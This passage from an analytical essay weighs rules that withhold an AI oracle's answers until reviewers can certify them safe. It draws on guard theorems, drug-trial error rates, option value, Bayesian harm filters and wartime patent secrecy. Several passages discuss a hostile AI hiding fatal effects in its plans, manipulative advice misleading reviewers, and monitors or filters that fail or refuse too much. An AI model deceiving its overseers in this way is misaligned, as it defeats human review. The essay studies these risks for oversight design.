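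We also can't infer from the theorem how often a guard will make mistakes in ordinary use. The infinitely many harmless outputs that a sound guard blocks might all be programs that nobody would request. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some sound guard wrongly blocks outputs less often than that rate. This guard passes only a finite list of common, harmless outputs, much like the list of approved outputs in Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle. But someone has to know which outputs belong on the list, and nobody knows whether a molecule based on new biology does.

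A low average error rate gives little protection against someone who is trying to obtain a dangerous answer. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the damage:

expected loss per use ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

Here *α* is the chance that an adversary is using the system, *σ* is the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* is the smallest loss such an output would cause. Suppose that 1 use in 10,000 comes from an adversary, who succeeds 1 time in 10, and that each success causes at least $1 billion of damage. The guard fails this way in only 1 use in 100,000, but the expected loss is at least $10,000 per use.

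Amer and colleagues therefore recommend writing a rule as a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the adversary it assumes. The strong wording for the molecule, which allows at most 1 in 1,000 to do serious harm, would need both assumptions added. A rate measured among hospitals that follow instructions may greatly understate the harm if a poisoner can choose which recipe to request.

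### How far each kind of answer can be certified

The table sorts five kinds of answer roughly by how much a check can establish, starting with the easiest.

| Answer | What a check can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a stated theorem | The formal statement follows from the axioms. | Whether the statement means what readers think, and what they could do with the result |
| Program with a limited running time | What the program does on every input that reviewers try | Other inputs, and harm from whatever text or data the program writes |
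| Molecule | Its structure, and its effects in the tests that chemists run | Injuries that appear years later, and poisonous variants |
| Device design | How a prototype behaves under the tested conditions | Behaviour at full size, and use of the physics in a weapon |
| Strategic advice | Whether its facts and arithmetic are right | How other people will react, and whether the advice manipulates the reader |

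A theorem's correctness can be checked almost completely, so reviewers can spend their time assessing whether it could cause harm. They could sort results by subject, as Chen's instruction did, certify whole areas of mathematics with no known use in an attack, and send theorems about encryption to specialists. Sorting by subject would sometimes fail, because a result in a seemingly unrelated area can turn out to matter for encryption, but it would let reviewers handle hundreds of manuscripts at once.

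Limiting a program's running time removes the obstacle Turing found. Reviewers can run the program until its time is up and see whether it does anything on their list of harmful actions. However, each run checks only one input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

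Engineers can get around this in two ways. They can prove that a particular program never takes certain actions, as researchers have done for the core of an operating system, or they can run the program under a monitor that stops it before it takes a forbidden action. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one. But writing a file is an ordinary action, and the file might contain the recipe for a poison. The monitor would then have to assess the text, and would face the same problem as a guard.

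Reviewers could also require the oracle to supply a proof of good behaviour with each program. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so a policy that forbids any program without a valid proof is decidable and has an exact guard. The guard would still withhold every harmless program for which the oracle could not find a proof.

The molecule is hard to certify because reviewers do not know enough about the biology. The guard theorem does not explain the difficulty, since nobody has shown that toxicity is undecidable. Tests and research can supply the missing knowledge. Reviewers can already certify close relatives of familiar drugs, and they may be able to certify the new molecule once chemists have studied others like it.

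A device design ranks somewhat lower because size can change how a device behaves. Engineers can put a prototype under a monitor that shuts it down if it overheats, but the monitor only helps if it acts faster than the device can fail, and nobody should assume it will when the device might release all its energy at once.

Strategic advice is the hardest to certify. Suppose a government asks an oracle how to end a border conflict, and the oracle recommends a sudden withdrawal from one valley. Reviewers can check the maps and troop numbers, but they cannot test the withdrawal in advance, and its result depends on an enemy who may guess what the government is doing. The advice also works by persuading its readers, so a manipulative answer may mislead the reviewers checking it. Amer and colleagues prove that no guard can identify exactly which messages are harmful when the recipient carries out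 any instructions perfectly and has unlimited time and memory. They stress that real people are not like this and that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

Asking the oracle only for answers that a machine can check would not make the answers safe, and it would leave out much of what people want. One of the main worries in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) is that an AI model that predicts text and other observations might, without its users' knowledge, predict what a malicious AI would write. A proof written by a malicious AI can be valid and still serve the AI's purposes.

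A check can miss what matters. Hubinger and colleagues give an example from earlier work, in which an AI predicts that a security camera will go on showing a diamond in a vault. The prediction may be correct even if a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Formal checks have the same weakness, because they cover only what someone has managed to write into the formal statement. For example, it is easy to state in Lean that a program sorts a list, but not that a drug will do more good than harm.

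### What the checkable answers are worth

If people can check only minor answers, a rule that withholds answers by default will block most of the answers that make an oracle valuable. Two AI researchers disagreed in 2022 about how much people can check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humans cannot check any AI output that would be enough to save the world. He had in mind a plan for a "pivotal act", a step large enough to stop anyone from building an AI that kills everybody. If people could already work out such a plan, they would not need an AI to find it, so a useful plan must rely on something the AI knows and people do not. People then cannot trace all the plan's effects, and a hostile AI could hide a fatal one among them.

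Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought the claim was probably wrong, because in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than producing it. He also rejected the assumption that one dramatic act must save the world, arguing that AI systems could instead contribute to ordinary research, including AI safety research, and that people could check those contributions as they arrived.

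Yudkowsky's argument works only if checking an answer means tracing all its important effects. Doctors often check treatments without doing that. They established that aspirin relieves pain long before anyone knew how it works, and they learned its dangers from experience. He can reply that learning from experience is useless when the first mistake kills everyone, which is true of a pivotal act but not of most cancer drugs. His argument also requires that many modest, checkable answers cannot together achieve what a pivotal act would. It is much stronger if the AI is trying to deceive its reviewers than if the AI is honest.

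Christiano is right about an oracle only if checking stays easy when the oracle knows far more than the checker and may be hiding something. Experience in research and development is a poor guide to this, because engineers mostly check the work of colleagues who want the product to succeed. The check must also cover harm. Engineers might confirm within a day that the energy device produces electricity and still not know after ten years whether someone could turn it into a bomb.

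OpenAI's manuscripts give each side some support. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that people may need years to validate all the manuscripts, so for people, checking was harder than producing. *New Math from OpenAI* has a section headed "Verification or Evaluation Is Not Always Easier Than Generation". Where a Lean version existed, a computer could do most of the checking, though it tested only whether the mathematics was right. Christiano's claim therefore holds up best in fields where people have built good tools for checking.

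A default-withhold rule can be worthwhile even if Yudkowsky is right, because most of the 700 certified answers in the tally could be useful without saving the world. But if he is right, the most valuable answers would be concentrated among the 250 whose danger reviewers cannot determine, and better checking would release few of them. If Christiano is right, many of those 250 are undetermined only because nobody has yet paid for the tests or built the tools, and a developer that funds both can expect to release more of them.

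## Setting the standard of proof: weighing harm, benefit and delay

Even good tests leave some doubt, so reviewers need to know how much they may accept. The strong wordings allowed serious harm from 1 molecule in 1,000 and a mass killing from 1 energy device in 100,000. Those figures are invented, but drafters can derive such a limit from the good and the harm an answer might do.

### The break-even probability

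Suppose that an answer will save *B* lives if it is harmless and kill *H* people if it is hazardous, and that reviewers put the chance that it is hazardous at *p*. The expected number of lives that release saves, minus the expected deaths, is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*

Withholding scores zero, because nothing changes. The two choices are equally good when *B* = *p*(*B* + *H*), which gives the break-even probability:

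*p*\* = *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If reviewers can only release or withhold an answer, they should release it when *p* is below *p*\* and withhold it when *p* is above *p*\*.

For an answer that could save 1 million lives or kill 1 billion people, *p*\* is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, which is almost exactly the limit in the strong wording for the molecule. If the answer could save only 10,000 lives and the possible harm stayed the same, *p*\* would fall to about 1 in 100,000, the limit for the energy device. Only the ratio of *B* to *H* matters, so a tenfold mistake about either moves the limit about tenfold.

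The formula assumes that a hazardous answer does no good. But an energy device might power cities and also serve as a weapon. The break-even probability is then *B*/*H*, which barely differs from the formula's result when *H* is so much larger than *B*. The formula also treats a billion deaths as 1,000 times as bad as a million. Anyone who thinks a billion deaths would also destroy civilisation should use a larger *H*.

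The estimates of harm and benefit should both count only what releasing the answer would add. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that AI developers base their limits for misuse on expected harm, and separate the harm people would do without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible. But a ceiling on expected harm alone would not work for single answers, because it ignores benefit. It would treat a cure for a common cancer the same as a recipe for slightly better paint if both had the same expected harm.

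### Releasing, studying or withholding

Reviewers can also study an answer before they decide. Suppose a year's study of the answer above delays its benefits at a cost of 50,000 of the 1 million lives. The study catches 80 per cent of hazardous answers, but it also leads reviewers to withhold 10 per cent of safe ones. The expected result of studying first is

(1 − *p*) × 0.9 × 950,000 − *p* × 0.2 × 1 billion

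The table gives the expected number of lives saved by each choice, to the nearest thousand or so.

| Chance that the answer is hazardous | Release now | Study first | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +900,000 | +835,000 | 0 |
| 0.05% | +500,000 | +755,000 | 0 |
| 0.2% | −1,002,000 | +453,000 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −4,005,000 | −149,000 | 0 |

Immediate release is best at a probability of 0.01 per cent, and withholding is best at 0.5 per cent. Between about 0.018 and 0.43 per cent, a range that includes the break-even probability, studying the answer first is best. At 0.05 per cent, releasing the answer now is better than withholding it for good, but a study is better still. At 0.2 per cent, immediate release would do great net harm on average, but withholding the answer without a study would mean about 453,000 fewer lives saved.

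The study is useless at either end of the table because its result should not change the decision. If reviewers start with a 0.5 per cent chance that the answer is hazardous and it passes, the chance falls only to 0.11 per cent. That is still above the break-even probability, which the year's delay has lowered to 0.095 per cent by reducing the benefit, so they should withhold the answer. If they start at 0.01 per cent and the answer fails, the chance rises only to 0.08 per cent, so they should release it anyway.

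If a study caught 99 per cent of hazardous answers instead of 80, studying would be better than withholding over a much wider range, up to a starting chance of 7.9 per cent. For answers that look fairly dangerous, spending money on better tests may therefore save more lives than arguing at length about the exact standard of proof.

### What drug trials suggest about error rates

American regulators usually allow a 2.5 per cent chance that a trial will lead them to approve a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what that chance should be for drugs that treat 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

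Montazerhodjat and Lo modelled a trial in which half the patients receive the new drug and the other half a placebo or an existing treatment. The drug either works, or is useless and has side effects, and before the trial both are equally likely. A mistaken approval exposes future patients to the side effects, and a mistaken rejection leaves them with the disease. The trial also does harm, because some participants may take a useless drug and each extra participant delays a good one. They looked for the number of patients and the pass mark that would minimise the expected total harm.

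To compare diseases, they added the deaths from each disease to the years people lived with disability it caused, weighted by the disability's severity. They divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The result runs from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. They put the side effects of a useless drug at 0.07 on the same scale.

| Disease | Severity | Americans affected | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-approval rate |
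|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 185,000 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 2,414 | 1.2% |

A false-approval rate of 27.9 per cent is the chance that a useless drug passes, not the share of approved drugs that are useless. For pancreatic cancer, that share would be about 22 per cent, because nearly all the effective drugs also pass.

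The customary standard, a 2.5 per cent false-approval rate and a 90 per cent chance of approving an effective drug, suits none of these diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that it would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and only about 17,500 sufferers. The standard is therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. Any single standard would have this fault, because the balance between harm and benefit differs from disease to disease.

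The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60 per cent before the trial instead of 50, the best false-approval rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The prostate figure is an average over millions of men, most of whom have a mild form of the disease. A man with advanced prostate cancer could reasonably accept much more risk.

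The model may also overstate the benefit of approval. It counts the whole severity of the disease as the loss from rejecting an effective drug, as if the drug would cure everyone. Under the break-even formula, with severities of *B* = 0.71 and *H* = 0.07, the regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug after the trial unless the chance that it is useless exceeds 91 per cent. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the disease's burden, that limit would be about 50 per cent.

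The severity of the disease is only part of the calculation for an oracle's answers, because if someone turns the molecule into a poison, the victims may be people who never had cancer. Suppose the molecule would save all 23,000 Americans with pancreatic cancer but might lead to a billion deaths. The break-even probability, at which expected deaths equal lives saved, would be about 1 in 44,000, however desperate the patients are.

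Someone has to choose the values of *B* and *H*. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients, perhaps joined by doctors, regulators and company executives, estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does. The FDA would still make the decisions alone, so that no group could exploit the system. A board for oracle answers would also need members who represent the possible victims of misuse. It should set the values before it knows what decision they would lead to in a particular case.

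### Why waiting can be worth its cost

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice of whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and later information might show that it was a mistake. They showed that the expected benefits of developing should count for less in such a case, even for someone indifferent to risk, because preserving the area keeps both choices open. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year, showing that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

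Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". In the example, reviewers who start at 0.05 per cent and compare only release with permanent withholding would release the answer. This would save 500,000 lives on average, but studying the answer first would save 755,000. The option of withholding the answer after a bad result is therefore worth about 255,000 lives, after subtracting the lives lost to the delay.

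Studying first loses its advantage if people can undo a release. Suppose the authorities could recall a hazardous answer before it killed more than 1 million people. If the chance that the answer is hazardous is 0.2 per cent before any study, immediate release would save about 996,000 lives on average and studying first about 853,000. Reviewers should then release the answer and watch what happens, as regulators do with some drugs, but they cannot do this with a recipe that anyone can copy.

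Waiting has option value only if reviewers learn something in the meantime. At 0.05 per cent, withholding the answer for a year without testing anything would reduce the lives saved from 500,000 to about 450,000, for no benefit. A rule that holds an answer "until more is known" should therefore specify what test will provide that knowledge and who will pay for it.

Some losses from waiting are also final, since patients who die during the study cannot benefit from its result. A treatment for an epidemic may be nearly worthless a year later, so withholding it can permanently remove an option, just as releasing it can. At 0.2 per cent, the study in the example remains worthwhile until about 555,000 of the million lives would be lost to the delay. Beyond that point, reviewers should withhold the answer without studying it, because immediate release is still much too dangerous.

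### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a value for *p*, and reviewers often have none for an undetermined answer. They might say only that the chance of disaster from the molecule is between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent, in which case any of the three choices could be right. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes situations in which people can imagine the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and suggests that AI may create such situations.

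One response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, releasing the answer leads to a billion deaths, and so does studying it first, because the study may miss the hazard. Maximin therefore favours withholding, even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion.

A milder version considers the worst plausible probability instead of the worst imaginable outcome. If *p* could be as high as 0.5 per cent, studying first has a negative expected result in the worst case, so reviewers should withhold the answer. If they can establish that *p* is at most 0.2 per cent, studying first saves at least 453,000 lives on average, so they should study it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which assumes unfavourable probabilities when nobody can state precise ones, from risk avoidance, which gives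 more weight to worse outcomes. The strict version fits risk avoidance. The milder one rests on ambiguity aversion, which suits a default-withhold rule better because evidence about the probability can change the decision.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and must care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees. The other options must have outcomes they could not accept, and those outcomes must be realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of precaution widely agree that far-fetched outcomes do not justify precautions.

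The energy device might meet Gardiner's conditions in a country that already has enough affordable electricity. Its people would gain something from cheaper power, but they can live without it, and there is a realistic danger that the design would release a city's energy all at once. The cancer molecule fails the condition about gains, because without it the patients are guaranteed only death from their disease, and they care a great deal about doing better than that.

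*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's claim that one principle captures our intuitions about clear cases of precaution. It argues that several practices from navigation, taken together, capture them better, and that no single rule or formula can express precaution. Drafters can accept this and still use Gardiner's conditions as a checklist, because they need only a rule that works for oracle answers.

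In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk, because "it leads in no directions at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The principle forbids the doctors to release the molecule until they show that release is safe, but it also forbids the reviewers to withhold it until they show that withholding is safe. The reviewers cannot show this, because patients will die without the molecule. The zero in the table's last column stands for a world in which a million people die whom the answer might have saved.

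A default-withhold rule avoids the paralysis by placing the burden of proof only on those who favor release. The objection still has force because drafters must justify placing it there. In the example, they can point out that the possible harm is 1,000 times the possible benefit and that nobody can reverse a release. But if the answer were a treatment for a plague that might kill a billion people, the worst outcomes of releasing and withholding it would be equally bad. Reviewers could not then decide by using maximin or a general appeal to caution.

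Sunstein (2020) argues in *Maximin* that the maximin rule is generally a "terrible idea" for regulation but may be attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst outcome is very bad and fairly probable. In the second, it is improbable but so bad that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison already justifies preventing it. The break-even formula covers both. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, and in the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities at all. He warns that in the last two situations the rule becomes hard to defend if preventing the worst outcome means giving up very large gains.

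The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed that decision-makers give some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best case. If *p* lies between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent, releasing the answer saves 900,000 lives at best and loses 4 million at worst. Studying it first saves 835,000 at best and loses 149,000 at worst. Studying is the better choice under this rule for any weight on the worst case between about 2 and 85 per cent. Two reviewers with very different attitudes to risk could therefore agree on a study, although they would disagree if they had to choose between releasing the answer and withholding it for good.

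### A filter built on plausible theories

An AI system might be able to work out which probabilities are plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that considers many theories of how the world works. The better a theory predicts the data, the more plausible it becomes. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The filter rejects the action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts that probability above a set limit.

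The filter ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction *α* of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it.

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of mass harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| No variant is a dangerous poison | 90% | 0.01% |
| A variant is a poison that few people could make | 9% | 0.5% |
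| A variant is a poison that almost anyone could make | 1% | 30% |

With *α* = 0.2, the filter keeps only the top theory and estimates the risk at 0.01 per cent. With *α* = 0.05, it also keeps the middle theory, and the estimate rises to 0.5 per cent. With *α* = 0.005, it keeps all three, and the estimate is 30 per cent. A reviewer who averaged the theories' risk estimates, weighted by plausibility, would get about 0.35 per cent. A filter with a high *α* can be less cautious than this average because it drops unlikely theories that predict a disaster.

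The filter comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *P* be the plausibility of the true theory before any data arrive. If *α* is less than *δ* × *P*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the following holds at all times and for every action:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept

If the true theory had a starting probability of 1 per cent and reviewers want to be 95 per cent sure that the guarantee holds, *α* must be below 0.0005. With more theories to consider, each one tends to start with a lower probability, so *α* has to be smaller. The filter then keeps more theories, which makes it more likely that one of them predicts harm.

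Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. An agent could pull one arm per turn for up to 25 turns. The agent had data on ten yes-or-no features of every arm but had to learn from the payouts which features were valuable. If a payout exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. They ran 10,000 games for each of several filters, including one that used the true probabilities, which a real filter would not have.

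When *α* was close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action. The agent rarely died, but it earned little, even when the researchers raised the limit on acceptable risk. When *α* was close to 1, the filter rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the filter performed about as well as one that averaged the theories. Sometimes the agent earned less and died more often than with the averaging filter, and sometimes the reverse. With a high *α*, the filter usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

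The experiment may overstate how much benefit caution sacrifices, because the machine exploded only on high payouts, which made the most rewarding arms the most dangerous. The researchers designed it that way to imitate a conflict between profit and safety, but a more effective cure need not be more dangerous. On the other hand, the agent had only 1,024 equally plausible theories to consider, one of which was certain to be true, and a 95 per cent guarantee would still have required an *α* below about 0.00005. A filter for new biology would have to cover far more theories, so it would probably be even stricter.

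The guarantee also fails if the true theory is not on the list. This weakness is serious in the case of the oracle's molecule, because its biology is new. Adding every theory anyone can imagine would help, but according to the paper, some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The paper lists excessive caution as an unsolved problem and suggests that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

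### Later versions of the filter

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also accounts for doubt about what counts as harm. Its proposed guardrail warns against an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This would flag a molecule that met a narrow definition of safety but violated the purpose of that definition. It would also lead the system to refuse an action when harm is plausible under only one reasonable interpretation.

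*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its own uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent's average performance eventually catches up with its best mentor's. It also proves that the agent, when acting on its own, will not be the first to cause any event that is simple enough to describe. A practical version has not yet been built, because the method relies on calculations that no computer can carry out exactly. A mentor would also help less with the molecule than with familiar tasks, because no human expert understands the biology.

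The most recent design, the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues described in July 2026 for their disinterested Predictor, uses a single probability of harm averaged over theories instead of relying on the worst plausible theory. Its threshold limits how much releasing an answer may multiply the odds of harm. Averaging should make the guardrail less likely to refuse everything because of one unlikely theory, but answers that multiply the odds equally can add very different numbers of expected deaths. Doubling the odds might raise the chance of a billion deaths from 1 to 2 in a million, which adds 1,000 expected deaths, or from 10 to 18 per cent, which adds about 82 million. The guardrail would treat the two answers alike, so drafters who borrow it should also limit the added probability.

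The 2026 design sets one limit for each answer and another for the whole period in which people use the system. A default-withhold rule needs both. If reviewers released 1,000 answers, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent, even though each release would have met the break-even standard.

Bengio and colleagues also state that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis. The energy device may fit that assumption where people already have enough power, but the molecule does not, because some patients will die if reviewers withhold it. A guardrail that counted those deaths would have to compare them with the expected deaths from release. That comparison requires an estimate of *B*, which is hard to obtain for an untried cure.

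## Counting what is forgone: cures, energy and other advances

To estimate *B*, the good that releasing an answer would do, reviewers need four figures:

- *V*, the benefit each year if the answer is true and people use it
- *q*, the chance that it is true and usable
- *T*, the number of years before people would get the same benefit by another route
- *r*, the share of the benefit that a partial release would recover, for example if one hospital made the drug and kept the recipe secret

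If reviewers withhold the answer until the other route delivers, the expected loss is

loss = *V* × *q* × *T* × (1 − *r*)

In a hypothetical case, a cancer kills 50,000 people a year, and a molecule would save 20,000 of them if it worked. In American figures from the 1970s, fewer than one in ten compounds entering human trials became products, so the reviewers put *q*, the chance that the molecule works, at 10 per cent. They expect other researchers to deliver an equally good treatment 12 years later, and they think a few hospitals could treat 30 per cent of the patients without revealing the recipe. The expected loss from withholding the molecule is therefore 20,000 × 0.1 × 12 × 0.7, or 16,800 lives. If they withheld it for only two years, the expected loss would be 2,800. The calculation leaves out the length of the clinical trials because they are needed either way.

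If *B* is 16,800 lives and *H* is a billion possible deaths, the break-even probability is about 1 in 60,000. But each of the four figures is uncertain, and the errors multiply.

| Estimate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved each year (*V*) | 5,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance that it is true and usable (*q*) | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Years until another route (*T*) | 3 | 12 | 25 |
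| Share recovered by partial release (*r*) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected loss in lives | 120 | 16,800 | 270,000 |

The highest figure is 2,250 times the lowest. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is smaller, but reviewers should still report a range. The chance that the molecule works varies fifteenfold, more than any other estimate in the table, so spending money on testing it on tumour cells would probably improve the result more than spending it on a better count of patients.

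For the energy device, *r* could be much higher. One guarded plant could sell electricity to millions of people who never see the design. A drug is harder to keep secret, because a chemist can analyse a pill.

### When would someone else have found it?

Reviewers will find *T* especially hard to estimate because it depends on work that other researchers have not published. A dispute in September 2026 shows how inaccurate their estimates could be.

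That month, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how copies of the company's AI model Claude searched 1.9 billion protein clusters for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In one family, the gene for the enzyme sat near a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours on a search that could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

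Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". His group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its research with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, but he thought it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's phrase "autonomous discovery" suggested. Anthropic has denied wrongdoing.

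Other researchers were also close to this discovery. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme in one of these viruses, and the non-coding DNA beside it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

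Whether Claude had learned anything from Mestre hardly affects the loss estimate. If he is right that the findings match, the Copenhagen group already had the result, and withholding Claude's answer would have delayed it only until the group published, which might have taken months. Reviewers who searched the journals that September would have found the 2021 paper but not the Copenhagen work, and might have guessed a delay of ten years. If the true delay was six months, they would have overestimated the loss twentyfold.

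Asking specialists in confidence is one option, but the questions might reveal the withheld answer. Researchers could instead deposit sealed, dated descriptions of their unpublished work with a trusted body, which would compare them with the withheld answers and report only whether anything matched.

The case is a poor guide to the oracle's molecule, though. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI excels at the "needle in a haystack search" rather than the imaginative breakthrough. Anyone with the same databases could have run this search, whereas a treatment based on biology that nobody yet understands might take other researchers decades to find. The discovery's value is also unknown, because nobody has established what the enzyme system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results did not demonstrate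 gene editing.

### A few held answers may carry most of the value

Drafters can also misjudge the total loss by counting only the answers the rule withholds. In the tally, the reviewers withheld 240 of the 940 harmless answers, about a quarter. If all the harmless answers were equally valuable, about a quarter of their value would be lost.

But suppose the 700 certified answers are worth 1 unit each. Of the 240 harmless answers that reviewers withhold under the rule, 230 are also worth 1 unit each, nine are worth 100 each and one, the cancer molecule, is worth 5,000. The reviewers would then be withholding about 90 per cent of the total value. If better tests let them certify all but the molecule and nine of the 1-unit answers, they would be withholding only about 1 per cent of the harmless answers but still about 73 per cent of the value.

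The selection problem arises if a few answers are worth far more than the rest and reviewers are less likely to understand those few.

There is good evidence that value is this uneven. In 2000 the economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff reported that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of total returns, depending on the sample. An oracle's answers could easily be just as uneven in value.

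It is much less certain that the most valuable answers are the hardest to understand. The nearest evidence comes from inventions that the United States kept secret during the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that patents under secrecy orders later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year. But officials understood those inventions and hid them because they were useful in war. The figure therefore suggests that dangerous inventions tend to be important, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of inventions that are hard to understand.

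The rest is conjecture. Answers that go beyond known science could change it more, as Yudkowsky's argument about checking implies. They may also be wrong more often, so a higher *V* could come with a lower *q*. And some very valuable answers are easy to test even when nobody can explain them, as was the case with aspirin.

Fully testing a random sample of held answers would show how often the rule withholds wrongly, but it would probably miss this problem. If the reviewers tested 10 of the 250 held answers, they would have only a 4 per cent chance of including the molecule. They should also test some answers chosen because they would be extremely valuable if true.

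### What wartime secrecy cost inventors

Gross's study is also one of the few to measure what happens when a government withholds inventions in bulk. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". The applicant received no patent while the order lasted and had no right of appeal. Anyone who disclosed the invention could lose the patent rights and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. Any one of four reviewing agencies could trigger an order by recommending it, but the Patent Office could lift the order only if all four agreed.

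The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly 1 in 25 applications. At the height of the war, it hid nearly one in three or four applications in computing and communications, which included radar. It cancelled almost all the orders on 30 November 1945.

That mass cancellation made it possible to measure the effect of secrecy, because an invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only months. Gross measured how secret patents differed from open ones of the same class and filing year, then examined how that difference changed between early and late filings. Comparing secret and open patents directly would have been misleading, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy.

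Among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940. By one estimate, they received about 1.65 times as many citations. The gap came mostly from citations in patents that other people filed three or four years after the original, and it later faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without causing the original ideas to be permanently forgotten.

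Contractors' patents showed no such effect. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with reliable partners, especially military suppliers, so limited sharing may have preserved much of the benefit. But the government was also their customer, which may have protected their research in other ways. When Gross analysed contractors and other inventors together, the effect on the chance of citation disappeared, so the finding depends on separating the two groups.

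Secrecy also affected companies' later choices. Companies were more likely to stop patenting in a field if a larger share of their patents there had been ordered secret, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government research contracts accounted for most of the difference. Gross thinks the pattern among small companies suggests they did less research, though some companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. A developer might likewise respond to a default-withhold rule by no longer asking its oracle about subjects where reviewers usually withhold the answers, and a count of withheld answers would not include that loss.

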